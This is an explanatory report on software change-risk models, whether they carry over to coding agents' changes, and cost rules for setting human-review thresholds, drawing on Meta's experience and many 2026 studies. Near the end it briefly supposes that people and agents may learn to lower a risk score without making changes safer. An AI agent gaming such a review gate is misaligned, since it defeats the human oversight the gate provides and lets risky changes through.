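Meta measures the share of incidents captured when a given share of changes is held, which depends much less on how rare incidents are. On this measure, XGBoost looks far better than anything Meta has reported from a test. It flagged about 4% of Prime Video's changes and caught 79% of the risky ones, while Meta's best model in 2024 caught 26% by holding 5%. The method may be better, but differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. Kurup and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation instead of dividing their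 data by date, and the 149 risky changes came from only 100 code reviews, so closely related changes may have appeared in both the training and the test data. They plan to run the model alongside live events without letting it affect releases, which would show how well it predicts future incidents.

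## Whether risk models carry over to changes written by agents

The risk models described so far, including Meta's 2024 models, learned mostly from changes that people wrote. A company that uses such a model on a coding agent's changes assumes that two changes with the same features are equally risky, whoever wrote them. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data someone applies it to.

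Some shifts do little harm. If agents submit more eight-file changes than people do, the invented model in the previous section will flag more changes, but each estimate will still be right. If agents' changes have twice the odds of an incident at every combination of features, the model's estimates for them will all be too low, but it will still rank them in the correct order. Adding ln 2, or about 0.7, to z for every agent change would fix the estimates. A change in the weights is more serious. If editing eight files is risky for a person but routine for an agent, the model will also rank agents' changes wrongly, and only data about agents can correct it.

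### Which features keep their meaning

Of the standard features in risk models, the author's experience is the most likely to lose its meaning when an agent writes the change. A person who has edited a subsystem 100 times has usually learned something about it. An agent often starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, so it may know no more about the subsystem on its hundredth edit than on its first. The agent's account also keeps its edit count when the vendor replaces the underlying model, so the count can include edits made by a different model.

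A risk model may also credit an agent's commits with a human developer's experience. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Codex commits under the developer's own GitHub login, and that fewer than 2% of those commits carry any mark of the agent.

The number of reviewers, one of the most important features in Meta's logistic model, also means something different for agents' changes, because some or all of the reviewers may be agents. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, agents did all the reviewing in 57.6% and people did all of it in 8.1%.

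The same feature can even predict opposite outcomes for changes written by people and by agents. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of merging by 2.7% for a person's pull request and lowered them by 2.8% for an agent's. Over ten comments, that is a rise of about 31% and a fall of about 25%, respectively. Merging is not the same outcome as causing an incident, but a risk model could contain similar reversals.

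A change's size and spread measure the same thing whether a person or an agent wrote it, though their typical values differ. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests differ from people's mainly in how many files they touch and how they divide the work into commits, and only slightly in the number of lines. The text describing a change differs much more. In *Agent or Human?* (2026), the typical commit message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for people working in the same repositories. Meta's language models take each change's title and test plan as input, so they could misjudge the risk of agents' changes if they had learned to associate long explanations with careful programmers.

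The history of the edited files should carry over best, because it describes the code and not the author. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tried to predict which of 6,661 files in agents' pull requests people would later modify. A logistic regression on each file's size and recent changes ranked a modified file above an unmodified one 78% of the time, compared with 70% for models that used the words in the code. In a separate test of how soon files would be modified, the author's record was among the weaker features. However, people eventually modified about 80% of the files, and a modification may be a new feature or a routine update. The result shows that frequently changed files keep changing after an agent edits them, but not that they break.

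### Breaking changes by type of task

The purpose of a change is another standard feature, and here there is evidence that the weights differ. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, compared 4,798 pull requests by agents with 1,026 by people, all from Python projects. The data came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests from five coding agents and from people, which many of the studies below also use. A program searched each edited file for 17 patterns that could break other code, such as a removed function or an altered parameter. It found one in 3.45% of the agents' file edits and 7.40% of the people's, but the comparison depended on the task:

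| Type of task | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| new feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| refactoring (reorganising code) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| chores, such as routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

A model fitted to the human edits would rank refactoring as safer than adding a feature. For agents, it should rank refactoring as riskier, because their refactoring edits contained a potential break more than twice as often as their feature edits. Applying the same correction to all agent changes would leave the two in the wrong order.

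These are potential breaks, and some of the altered functions may have no users. The human sample averages about 36 file edits per pull request, compared with 5 for agents, so a few very large pull requests could have skewed the human figures. The rates also varied between agents, from 2.62% for Codex to 5.10% for Claude Code.

### Reverts and repairs after merging

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, 33,596 of them from the same five agents and 4,027 from people. For each merged one, the study looked at the file it had changed most and collected the commits to that file over the next 90 days. A pull request counted as reverted if the message of one of those commits described a revert:

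| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted | Odds compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | 1.00 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |

Only the differences for Codex and Devin were statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Agents also differed in how often a pattern search found security weaknesses in their code. The search found at least one weakness in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 9.5% of Claude Code's and 2.9% of all agents' combined, compared with 4.6% of people's. Kraishan concludes that treating AI-generated code as one category hides differences that maintainers need to know about. This suggests that a risk model should include which agent wrote a change, not only whether an agent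 wrote it.

The study also counted follow-up commits per 100 changed lines. The median was 0.5 for Claude Code and 5.3 for people, but much of that gap comes from dividing by the size of the pull request. Claude Code's typical pull request had 495 changed lines, compared with 52 for people, so three follow-up commits would give a score of 0.6 for Claude Code and 5.8 for a person.

Kraishan's revert rates may be so high because the method, as described, would also count reverts of other changes to the same file. By comparison, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32% lower than for human commits, which puts the human rate at about 1.6%. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests in Kraishan's study came from repositories in the human sample, so at least 8,000 of the Codex pull requests in the table must come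 from other projects. Some of Codex's apparent advantage may be due to those projects.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for repairs instead of reverts, searching for later pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by an earlier one. They used human annotators and a language model to check each match. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests had needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. If that ratio held for incidents at every combination of features, a model would have to add about 0.5 to z for agents, as much as the invented model adds when the number of edited files doubles.

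Among the five agents, Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes, at 5.5%, but the lowest rate of reverts in Kraishan's data. The two studies cover different projects, but a correction based on reverts would lower Codex's risk scores relative to other agents', while one based on fixes would raise them.

A third approach is to follow individual lines of code. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, did this in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed or deleted agents' lines about as often as people's overall, but they made corrective changes to agents' lines at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The estimated rate of reverts was 42% higher for agents' lines, but the interval is wide enough to include a much lower rate. Projects varied greatly, and the relative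 burden of maintaining agents' code was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. This link may not be causal, but it is a reason for a company to measure its own rate.

By contrast, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests from each group in Python projects. They found that agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The studies don't establish which group is riskier, because tasks aren't randomly assigned to agents and people, and the studies count different things. Still, given their results, it isn't safe to assume that the two groups have the same base rate.

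### Building on an agent's earlier changes

A change can also make later work on the code harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the same agent had left after its earlier tasks. The task and its hidden tests were the same both times, so the difference in results measures the effect of the earlier changes.

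Five agent systems, each with two language models, produced 1,996 such pairs. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they started from their own code. The gap widened to 14 points when success also required every test from the earlier tasks to pass:

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
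| failed at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| all pairs | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% partly reflects the definition of success, because an agent that did not fix an old failure could not succeed. But in the same pairs, the agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 points less often. In 28% of the cases with an earlier failure, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the problem was sometimes unfinished work rather than bad code.

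The agent's code was as good a starting point as the developers' when it passed the earlier tests. Whether the code being edited passes its tests may therefore be a more useful input to a risk model than who wrote it. However, the experiment used tests that were hidden from the agents, while a company knows only about failures that its own tests detect.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the number of dependents, the parts of the program that rely on the changed code, explained when an agent did worse starting from its own code than from the developers' code. They used 619 pairs in which the agent's code passed the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task. The number of dependents had no clear link with success, failure or the amount of text the agent processed. An increase of one standard deviation in dependents multiplied the odds of failing a task that the agent could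 solve from the developers' code by about 1.5. There were only 36 such failures, so the 95% interval is wide (0.7 to 5.6) and a large effect remains possible.

This finding is about how hard the next task became, not whether the change broke its dependents, so it is not evidence against using a change's reach to predict harm. Half of the projects also had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, so a change in them could have few distant dependents.

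### The missing test

No published study appears to have trained a defect or incident model on people's changes and then measured its accuracy on agents' changes. The closest work either predicts a different outcome or analyzes the two groups separately. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports on models trained to predict which pull requests maintainers would merge. The best F1 was 0.958, barely above the 0.957 from predicting that every pull request would be merged. The best model ranked a merged pull request above a rejected one 68% of the time. The researchers also ran the experiment on each group separately, but they did not train on one and test on the other.

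A company with its own incident records could run the missing test by scoring agents' changes with its existing model, without acting on the scores, and waiting to see which changes cause incidents. This may take a long time, because at the 0.17% incident rate in Meta's 2024 test, about 59,000 agent changes would produce only 100 incidents. Fixes are more common. At the rate that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured, 2,700 merged pull requests would produce about 100 fixes within a month, half of them in the first week. Checking the model's ranking against fixes first would give an early warning if the model had failed, but success would not prove that it could predict incidents.

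It is also hard to tell which changes agents wrote. Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. An agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had each made some in 22%, and a person had made them all in 6%. Changes attributed to people may also contain undisclosed AI-written code. Both errors would tend to make agent and human changes look more alike than they are.

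### Are agents' changes easier or harder to predict?

Agents' changes may be easier to predict because they are more uniform. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers used agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, which would give a model many examples of each kind. Pansuriya and colleagues found it slightly easier to predict which pull requests would be merged when agents wrote them, probably because their format is more regular. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a model based on simple features such as file types and the size of the edit predicted review effort very well. The 20% of agents' pull requests with the highest scores included 69% of those that later took the most effort to review. This result may not carry over to predicting faults, because review effort depends heavily on the size of the edit, which is known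 at the start, when a fault may not be visible.

Agents can also leave a fuller record of their work, including the commands they ran and the attempts that failed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a sign that such a record would help predict which changes will need a fix. Across all repositories, agents' pull requests that later needed a fix looked almost the same at merge time as those that didn't. Within a repository, however, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, after adjusting for the number of files. Many commits probably mean that the agent struggled, and a complete log would also show attempts that were never committed.

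More data will not necessarily mean better labels. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, report that GitHub was processing 275 million commits a week by early April 2026, compared with one billion in all of 2025. When they used two automatic methods to find security fixes in OpenSSL, the methods agreed on only 16 commits, and each found more than 100 that the other missed.

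One reason agents may be harder to predict is that they change quickly. If a vendor replaces an agent's model every three months and incident labels take three months to settle, a company using the agent will never have reliable labels for its current version. Rahman and colleagues' results for Devin show how quickly a measured difference between an agent and people can change. Over the whole study, later commits modified Devin's lines at about the same rate as people's, but the rate was 39% lower among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025. Only 133 of Devin's pull requests fell in that period, and its tasks may have changed along with its model, so the cause is unclear. Most of the AIDev evidence is also from 2025, and today's agents may make different mistakes.

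Agents' faulty changes can also look plausible. Pansuriya and colleagues' models misjudged some pull requests that had clear titles, concise descriptions and small edits, but that reviewers rejected for faulty logic or missing tests. An agent can describe a wrong change as fluently as a correct one, so a model may lack the clue that a hurried person's careless description can give.

Copies of the same model can repeat the same mistake. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found that code from three families of AI models contained a very large number of functions with unused arguments. That fault is usually harmless, and a simple check can find it once somebody knows to look, but a repeated fault that nobody knows about is more dangerous.

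Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, each with a 0.2% chance of causing an incident. If the faults are independent, it should expect two incidents and would be very unlucky to have ten. If all 1,000 changes come from an agent making the same edit in different repositories, there may instead be a 0.2% chance that all of them fail. The expected number of incidents is still two, and a risk model could score every change correctly in both cases. But a gate that checks changes one at a time would let all 1,000 through together. Releasing a few first and waiting for the results would protect the rest.

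## How prediction errors should set the threshold for human review

A risk score ranks changes, but how many of them a person should read also depends on the cost of a review, how often reviewers find the fault, and the cost of an incident.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that a change causes an incident if nobody reviews it, and L the average loss from an incident. Let d be the chance that a reviewer finds the fault, and c the cost of the review, including any delay. The review prevents an expected loss of p × d × L, so it is worth doing if:

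p × d × L > c

Dividing both sides by d × L gives the review threshold:

p > c / (d × L)

The rule leaves out the cost of repairing the fault because, as Herbold (2019) points out in *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction*, a company pays for the repair whether it finds the fault before or after release.

In an invented example, a company makes 100,000 changes a year, and 100 of them would cause an incident without review. The company's score flags the riskiest 10% of changes, which include 60 of the 100 harmful ones. Adams and colleagues use the same percentages to illustrate the aim of Meta's score. A review costs $50, an incident costs $100,000, and reviewers find half of the faults. The threshold for review is therefore 50 / (0.5 × 100,000), or 0.1%.

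| | Flagged changes | Passed changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Number that would cause an incident | 60 | 40 |
| Chance of an incident per change | 0.6% | 0.044% |
| Cost of reviewing them all | $500,000 | $4,500,000 |
| Loss that review would prevent | $3,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

The company should review the flagged changes and let the others proceed. Although 99.4% of the flagged changes are false alarms and the score's F1 is only about 0.01, each dollar spent on reviewing them prevents six dollars of loss. Reviews and incidents together cost $7.5 million a year under this policy, compared with $10 million if the company reviewed either nothing or everything. Those last two costs are equal because the base rate happens to equal the threshold. Under the policy, 70 incidents still happen, 40 from unflagged changes and 30 that reviewers overlook.

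A company rarely knows its average loss exactly, but it may know the rough size. Herbold derives the range in which a gate costs less than either reviewing nothing or reviewing everything. If every review costs the same and each fault lies in one change, the range is:

flagged changes / (harmful flagged changes × d) < L / c < passed changes / (harmful passed changes × d)

In the example, the ratio of loss to review cost is 2,000, which is between the limits of 10,000 / 30 = 333 and 90,000 / 20 = 4,500. With $50 reviews, the gate saves money as long as the average incident costs between about $17,000 and $225,000.

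The averages in the table don't show whether 10% is the best share to flag. Suppose the next-riskiest 10% of changes contains 15 of the 40 harmful changes below the current cut-off. Each change in that group then has, on average, a 0.15% chance of causing an incident, so the company should review them too. The best cut-off is the score at which a change has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident.

### Twice as many changes

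If coding agents double the company's output to 200,000 changes, with the same proportion of harmful ones, the score will flag 20,000 changes, including 120 harmful ones. It will miss 80 harmful changes, up from 40, even though it is as accurate as before. To keep that number at 40, it would have to catch 80% of harmful changes instead of 60% while still flagging only 10% of all changes.

The number of reviews also doubles. If reviewers still have time for only 10,000 reviews, the company can flag only the riskiest 5% of changes, and more than 80 harmful changes will probably pass. In that case, a review also costs more than $50, because reading one flagged change means leaving another unread.

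The volume of code to review is growing. Adams and colleagues report that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, that agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase, and that reviewers handled a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours. The changes that people submitted also roughly doubled in length, which makes each one more work to review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a GitHub figure of more than 17 million pull requests opened by agents in June 2026, and Faros AI data in which the median time in review was 441.5% longer when organisations used AI most than when they used it least.

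### Protecting consumers and paying for checks

Su and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the components that depend on a change. Before releasing it, an agent can update a consumer to work with the new version, at a cost of m. If it leaves the consumer alone and the consumer breaks, the damage is D. With β as the chance of breakage, the agent should update the consumer if:

β > m / D

This is the review rule with d = 1, because Su and colleagues assume that an update always works. In their experiments, m = 0.05 and D = 0.25, so the threshold is 20%.

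The agent can also pay k for a check that reveals whether the consumer will break, and then update it only if necessary. This has an expected cost of k + βm. The agent should buy the check if that is less than the cost of updating straight away and less than the expected damage from doing nothing:

k + β × m < min(m, β × D)

If a check carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent should check a consumer when β, the probability that the consumer breaks, is between 5% and 80%. At a penalty of 0.02, the range narrows to 10% to 60%. The agent should leave the consumer alone if β is below the range and update it without checking if β is above. A graph search treats every consumer as certain to break or certain to keep working, so its predictions can never justify a check.

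Su and colleagues estimate β by having their language model predict the broken components up to 64 times and counting how often each consumer appears. The smallest nonzero estimate is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. That is precise enough for a threshold of 20%, but the 0.1% threshold in the review example would require at least 1,000 predictions per change.

The rules were tested on 40 tasks in synthetic systems. Each task starts with a return of 1, which drops by 0.25 for every service left broken, 0.05 for every update, and 0.05 for releasing the change. Any checks the agent runs also lower the return. A trial run lowers it by 0.05 and reveals everything the change would break.

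| Plan | Return | Spent on checks or trial runs |
|---|---|---|
| update what the graph search marks | 0.685 | 0 |
| update according to the model's predictions | 0.757 | 0 |
| check uncertain consumers, at 0.01 each | 0.764 | 0.012 |
| check every consumer, at 0.01 each | 0.826 | 0.046 |
| check every consumer, at 0.02 each | 0.780 | 0.092 |
| trial run for every change | 0.823 | 0.050 |
| trial run only when the model's predictions justify it | 0.823 | 0.010 |

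At both prices, checking every consumer did better than relying on the model alone. The spending implies about 4.6 checks per task, so the model's plan would have matched this only at a price of about 0.025 per check, a tenth of the damage from one broken service. When the consumers' tests cost less than that to run, a company should run them all. Su and colleagues say their method is meant for systems where checks cost more.

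Running trials only when the model's predictions triggered them gave the same return as running them every time, with a fifth of the total penalty for trials. However, it protected the system less well. The returns include the trial penalty, and without it constant trials would have scored 0.873 and triggered trials 0.833. Triggered trials reduced the penalty by 0.04, but the agent lost the same amount through broken services and needless updates. A company that considers an outage worse than the 0.25 penalty Su and colleagues assigned might prefer to run the trial every time.

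The experiments also show that two predictors with the same F1 can lead to decisions of different quality. Su and colleagues took the true lists of broken components and added random errors until their F1 matched the model's. The corrupted lists led to fewer broken services than the model did when the task was to pick the safest of several changes. But the model gave the higher return in choosing which consumers to update, although this comparison required interpolating between two noise levels.

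A prediction error matters only if it changes the decision. A predictor that misses the same service in two competing changes has a low F1 but can still pick the safer change. Across the predictors that Su and colleagues tested, the damage from picking the wrong change correlated much more strongly with how often a predictor ranked two changes correctly (−0.93) than with its F1 (−0.56).

Older methods have the same problem. *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential* (Tunkel and Herbold, 2021) compared 20 accuracy measures with the money that defect predictors could save and found no stable relationship. Tunkel and Herbold attribute this to a few very large files, which account for most of the cost. Their best model could save money in only 63% of cases. They predicted defects in whole releases, not individual changes, but an agent's changes also vary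 greatly in size.

The case for a gate that follows the cost rule depends on five assumptions: the scores are calibrated, errors are independent, losses are bounded, reviewers catch the faults in the changes they are sent, and the scores stay valid once the company acts on them.

### Calibration when harm is rare

A score is calibrated if, among the changes it rates at 2%, about 2% turn out to be harmful. An uncalibrated score can still rank changes by risk, but a review threshold of 0.1% requires a calibrated one.

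Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, tested three defect predictors on the Qt and OpenStack projects, where 8% and 13% of changes were defective. They sorted the predictions into groups, compared each group's average prediction with its actual share of defects, and took the weighted average of the gaps. This calibration error ranged from 2 to 35 percentage points. The model with the largest error, a neural network called DeepJIT, greatly overestimated the risk.

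A company can often correct such a score without retraining the model. Platt scaling puts the model's raw output, q, through the logistic regression formula, with z = αq + b. The constants α and b come from fitting the formula to changes that the model did not see in training. On OpenStack, Platt scaling cut DeepJIT's error from 35 points to 2. Temperature scaling, which adjusts α but leaves b at zero, made no improvement. It can move a prediction towards or away from 50%, but not from above 50% to below, which is necessary to correct an overestimate when few changes are defective.

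Even an error of 2 percentage points is 20 times the threshold in the review example. A model that rated every change at zero would have an error of only 0.1 points in that example, but it would flag no changes for review. The company therefore needs to know the incident rate among changes whose scores are near the threshold, which takes a lot of data. If 10,000 such changes cause ten incidents, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%, so the company still can't tell whether it is above or below the threshold.

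A clean record can be just as uninformative if it covers too few changes. Meta requires some of its automated sources of changes to go 60 days without causing an incident before their changes can merge without human review. A source that makes ten changes a day makes 600 in that time. If each had a 0.2% chance of causing an incident, twice the threshold in the example, the source would still have a 30% chance of a clean record. Adams and colleagues report that Meta also requires a minimum number of changes, which addresses this problem if the minimum is in the thousands.

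A gate can tolerate large errors as long as they don't move changes across the threshold. In the example, the passed changes would have to be 2.25 times as risky as estimated before reviewing all of them broke even. If agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of an incident, the ratio that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for later fixes, the average risk of the passed changes would rise from 0.044% to about 0.07%, which is still below 0.1%. Individual changes near the threshold would be misclassified, but those mistakes do little harm because reviewing such changes is worth about as much as it costs.

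Recalibration can also make decisions worse. Su and colleagues adjusted their model's probabilities to match outcomes in the training systems. The return from checking uncertain consumers rose from 0.764 to 0.775 when a check cost 0.01, but fell from 0.760 to 0.738 when it cost 0.02. An adjustment fitted to one set of systems may not suit another, so a company should judge it by whether it improves decisions.

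### Correlated errors

Many companies use several checks in a row, such as a risk score, an AI reviewer and a person. A second check adds little if it misses the same changes as the first. The same applies when an agent both tests a change and forecasts its effects.

AI reviewers can miss the same bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. AI reviewers were good at finding textbook mistakes, such as a loop that stops one step too early. For bugs that required knowledge of a particular field, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the field and the family of models. One function used the wrong interpolation method, and all five runs of the reviewer commented on a different issue and declared the code correct, so repeating the review did not help.

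The cost rule still works when errors aren't independent, as long as d is measured on the faults that got past the earlier checks. This value can be much lower than d for faults in general. In the example, 30 harmful changes remain among the flagged ones after review, so each flagged change still has about a 0.3% chance of causing an incident. If a second reviewer would find half of the remaining faults, the threshold is again 0.1% and the second review is worth paying for. If the second reviewer tends to overlook the same faults and finds only 10% of them, the threshold rises to 0.5% and the review costs more than it saves. A company can estimate d for the remaining faults by planting faults and measuring what share of those missed by one reviewer are found by a second.

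Errors can also be correlated across changes, as when an agent makes the same faulty edit in 1,000 repositories. Engineers who can easily repair one service may take days to repair 1,000. The total loss can then be far more than 1,000 times the loss from one failure.

### Losses with no clear limit

The rule uses an average loss, and averages are unreliable when a few incidents cost far more than the rest. Herbold found no general way to estimate what a defect costs, because some defects are extremely expensive and others very cheap.

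Suppose that 99 of every 100 incidents cost the company $10,000 and one costs about $9 million. The average is still $100,000. But a company that has recorded 100 incidents has a 37% chance of never having seen an expensive one. A company that hadn't seen one would estimate the average loss at $10,000 and the threshold at 1%, and it would stop reviewing even the flagged changes. If the chance of a loss greater than x falls only in proportion to 1/x, only the value of the company limits the average, and no incident record is long enough to estimate it.

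It is best to use a different loss for each kind of change when setting the threshold. If a company can release a change in stages and roll it back quickly, an incident may cost only $10,000, which raises the threshold to 1% and makes human review unnecessary for most such changes. If a change could permanently delete customer records at a loss of $10 million, the threshold is 0.001%. Every such change needs review, even if its score puts it among the passed changes, because their 0.044% risk is still above that threshold. The score can stay the same, because only the threshold depends on the loss.

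This still doesn't account for losses the company hasn't imagined. An average is also unsuitable for judging a loss that would bankrupt the company, since later savings can't make up for it. Always requiring human approval for changes that could cause such a loss is safer than using any threshold.

### What reviewers catch

An experiment in *First Come First Served* (2022) gives some support for the example's 50% catch rate. In it, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a Java change with two planted defects. Of these reviewers, 52 found one defect, 50 found the other, and 30 found neither. The order of the files mattered for one of the defects, which 61% of reviewers found when its file came first but only 36% found when it came last. At $50 per review, those rates would put the threshold at 0.08% and 0.14%, respectively.

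Both planted defects were visible in the code under review. Someone who reviews the change from `cust` to `customer_id` sees a tidy edit, but the service that will fail is in another repository. The catch rate for silent breaks may therefore be far below 50%. Adams and colleagues report that experts examined the incidents caused by changes Meta's automated system had reviewed, and judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them. If that is right, human review of those changes would have taken time without preventing any of the incidents.

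Rarity may lower the catch rate further. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people search images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. When targets become rare, the share that people miss rises from about 10% to 30% or 40%. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that in the original experiment, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. People become more willing to conclude that nothing is there, though they remain as able to tell targets from other objects. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices.

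Reading code is a different task from searching an image, so the numbers may not carry over. But harmful changes are even rarer than the targets in that experiment, at about 0.6% of flagged changes. The gate still helps a little, because without it only 0.1% of the changes reviewers see would be harmful. A company could raise the share further by mixing in changes with planted faults, and could tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which short periods with many targets and feedback made people more alert during the long stretches that followed.

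Reviewers may also relax as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. Approval rates for people's pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals, but the study had no direct measure of code quality to test this.

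The decision in the example doesn't depend much on the catch rate. Reviewing the flagged changes saves money as long as reviewers find more than 8% of the harmful ones. Reviewing the passed changes would lose money even if reviewers found every harmful one, because the reviews would cost $4.5 million and prevent $4 million of losses.

An AI reviewer changes the calculation because it is so cheap. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and a manual check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort:

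| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort | Average fee per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 8.6 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 0.5 cents |

Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting is a strong gate. Some acceptances may have been reasonable, because the task descriptions for 32 of the 55 wrong changes may not have required what the failing tests checked. Without those 32, there is no longer evidence that more effort helps any of the three models.

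A weak gate can still save more than it costs. Across all settings, the models rejected about 9% of the correct changes. Having Opus review the example company's 90,000 passed changes would cost about $8,000 in fees. Human reviewers would then have to check about 7,700 harmless changes that Opus had rejected, which would cost about $390,000. If the model rejected half of the 40 harmful changes and people confirmed half of those rejections, the company would avoid ten incidents and save $1 million. This estimate assumes that faults that cause incidents are as easy to find as those in the Django changes, which is doubtful for silent breaks.

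### When the score guides decisions

A review gate alters the incident records used to train the next version of the score. In the example, reviewers stop 30 of the 60 harmful changes that were flagged, so the recorded incident rate for flagged changes is 0.3%, although it would be 0.6% without review. If reviewers stopped more than 93% of the harmful flagged changes, flagged changes would appear safer than passed ones. A model retrained on these records could learn to pass the changes that most need review.

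To avoid this, the company can label a change as harmful if a reviewer stopped it for a serious fault, even though it never caused an incident. These labels depend on the reviewer's judgement, and some of the faults would have done no damage. The changes passed without review don't have this problem, because the company can measure how often they cause incidents. The company in the example should expect about ten incidents a quarter from them. Twenty in one quarter would be strong evidence that the score had become less accurate or that the changes had become riskier.

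Reviewing a random 1% sample of the passed changes can reveal common defects, but the sample is too small to measure a risk of 0.044%. It contains 900 changes, costs $45,000 to review and includes, on average, about 0.4 harmful changes.

Once a score becomes a target, people and agents may also find ways to lower it without making their changes safer, so it can stop reflecting risk. Keeping the exact formula private and retraining the model regularly can slow this down, but neither prevents it.

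A company also can't judge its gate by comparing incident rates for changes that people reviewed and changes that they didn't, because the gate assigns changes to the two groups by their predicted risk. Adams and colleagues acknowledge this problem with Meta's system and add that the mix of eligible changes shifts as the system expands.

A fairer test is to choose at random which changes with scores near the threshold to review. This adds little expected cost, because a review at the threshold costs as much as it is expected to save. But the test takes a long time. Even with 10,000 changes in each group, the company in the example should expect about ten incidents without review and five with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

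## How companies use risk scores to hold or release changes

Meta first used its risk score to loosen code freezes, which are periods when engineers may not add changes to the shared code. Freezes cover busy times such as holidays, when an outage does the most damage. Mockus and colleagues report that Meta originally blocked every change during a freeze unless its author obtained an exception. Engineers objected that this also held up edits to internal tools, which could not cause an outage for users. Meta then restricted only changes to files its experts had listed, and later replaced the list with a statistical model.

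Meta sets a threshold by scoring several months of past changes and finding the score that a chosen share of them exceeds. An engineer whose new change scores above the threshold can still release it by giving an accepted reason or asking for approval. The score also has to stay steady while a change is under review. Because having more reviewers raises the risk score, Mockus and colleagues suggest using the expected number of reviewers instead of the current one, so that the score doesn't rise each time another person joins.

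Meta's first major test of the model lasted three days in July 2023. The model stopped 26% of changes, but engineers justified releasing about a third of those, so 17% of all changes had to wait. Meta had record traffic and no major incidents during the test, though three days is too short to show much.

### The winter of 2023

The larger test ran during the holiday season, from mid-November 2023 to January. The model held 16% of changes, and engineers released more than a third of these by giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter's freeze, 42% more changes entered the shared code and there were 52% fewer incidents.

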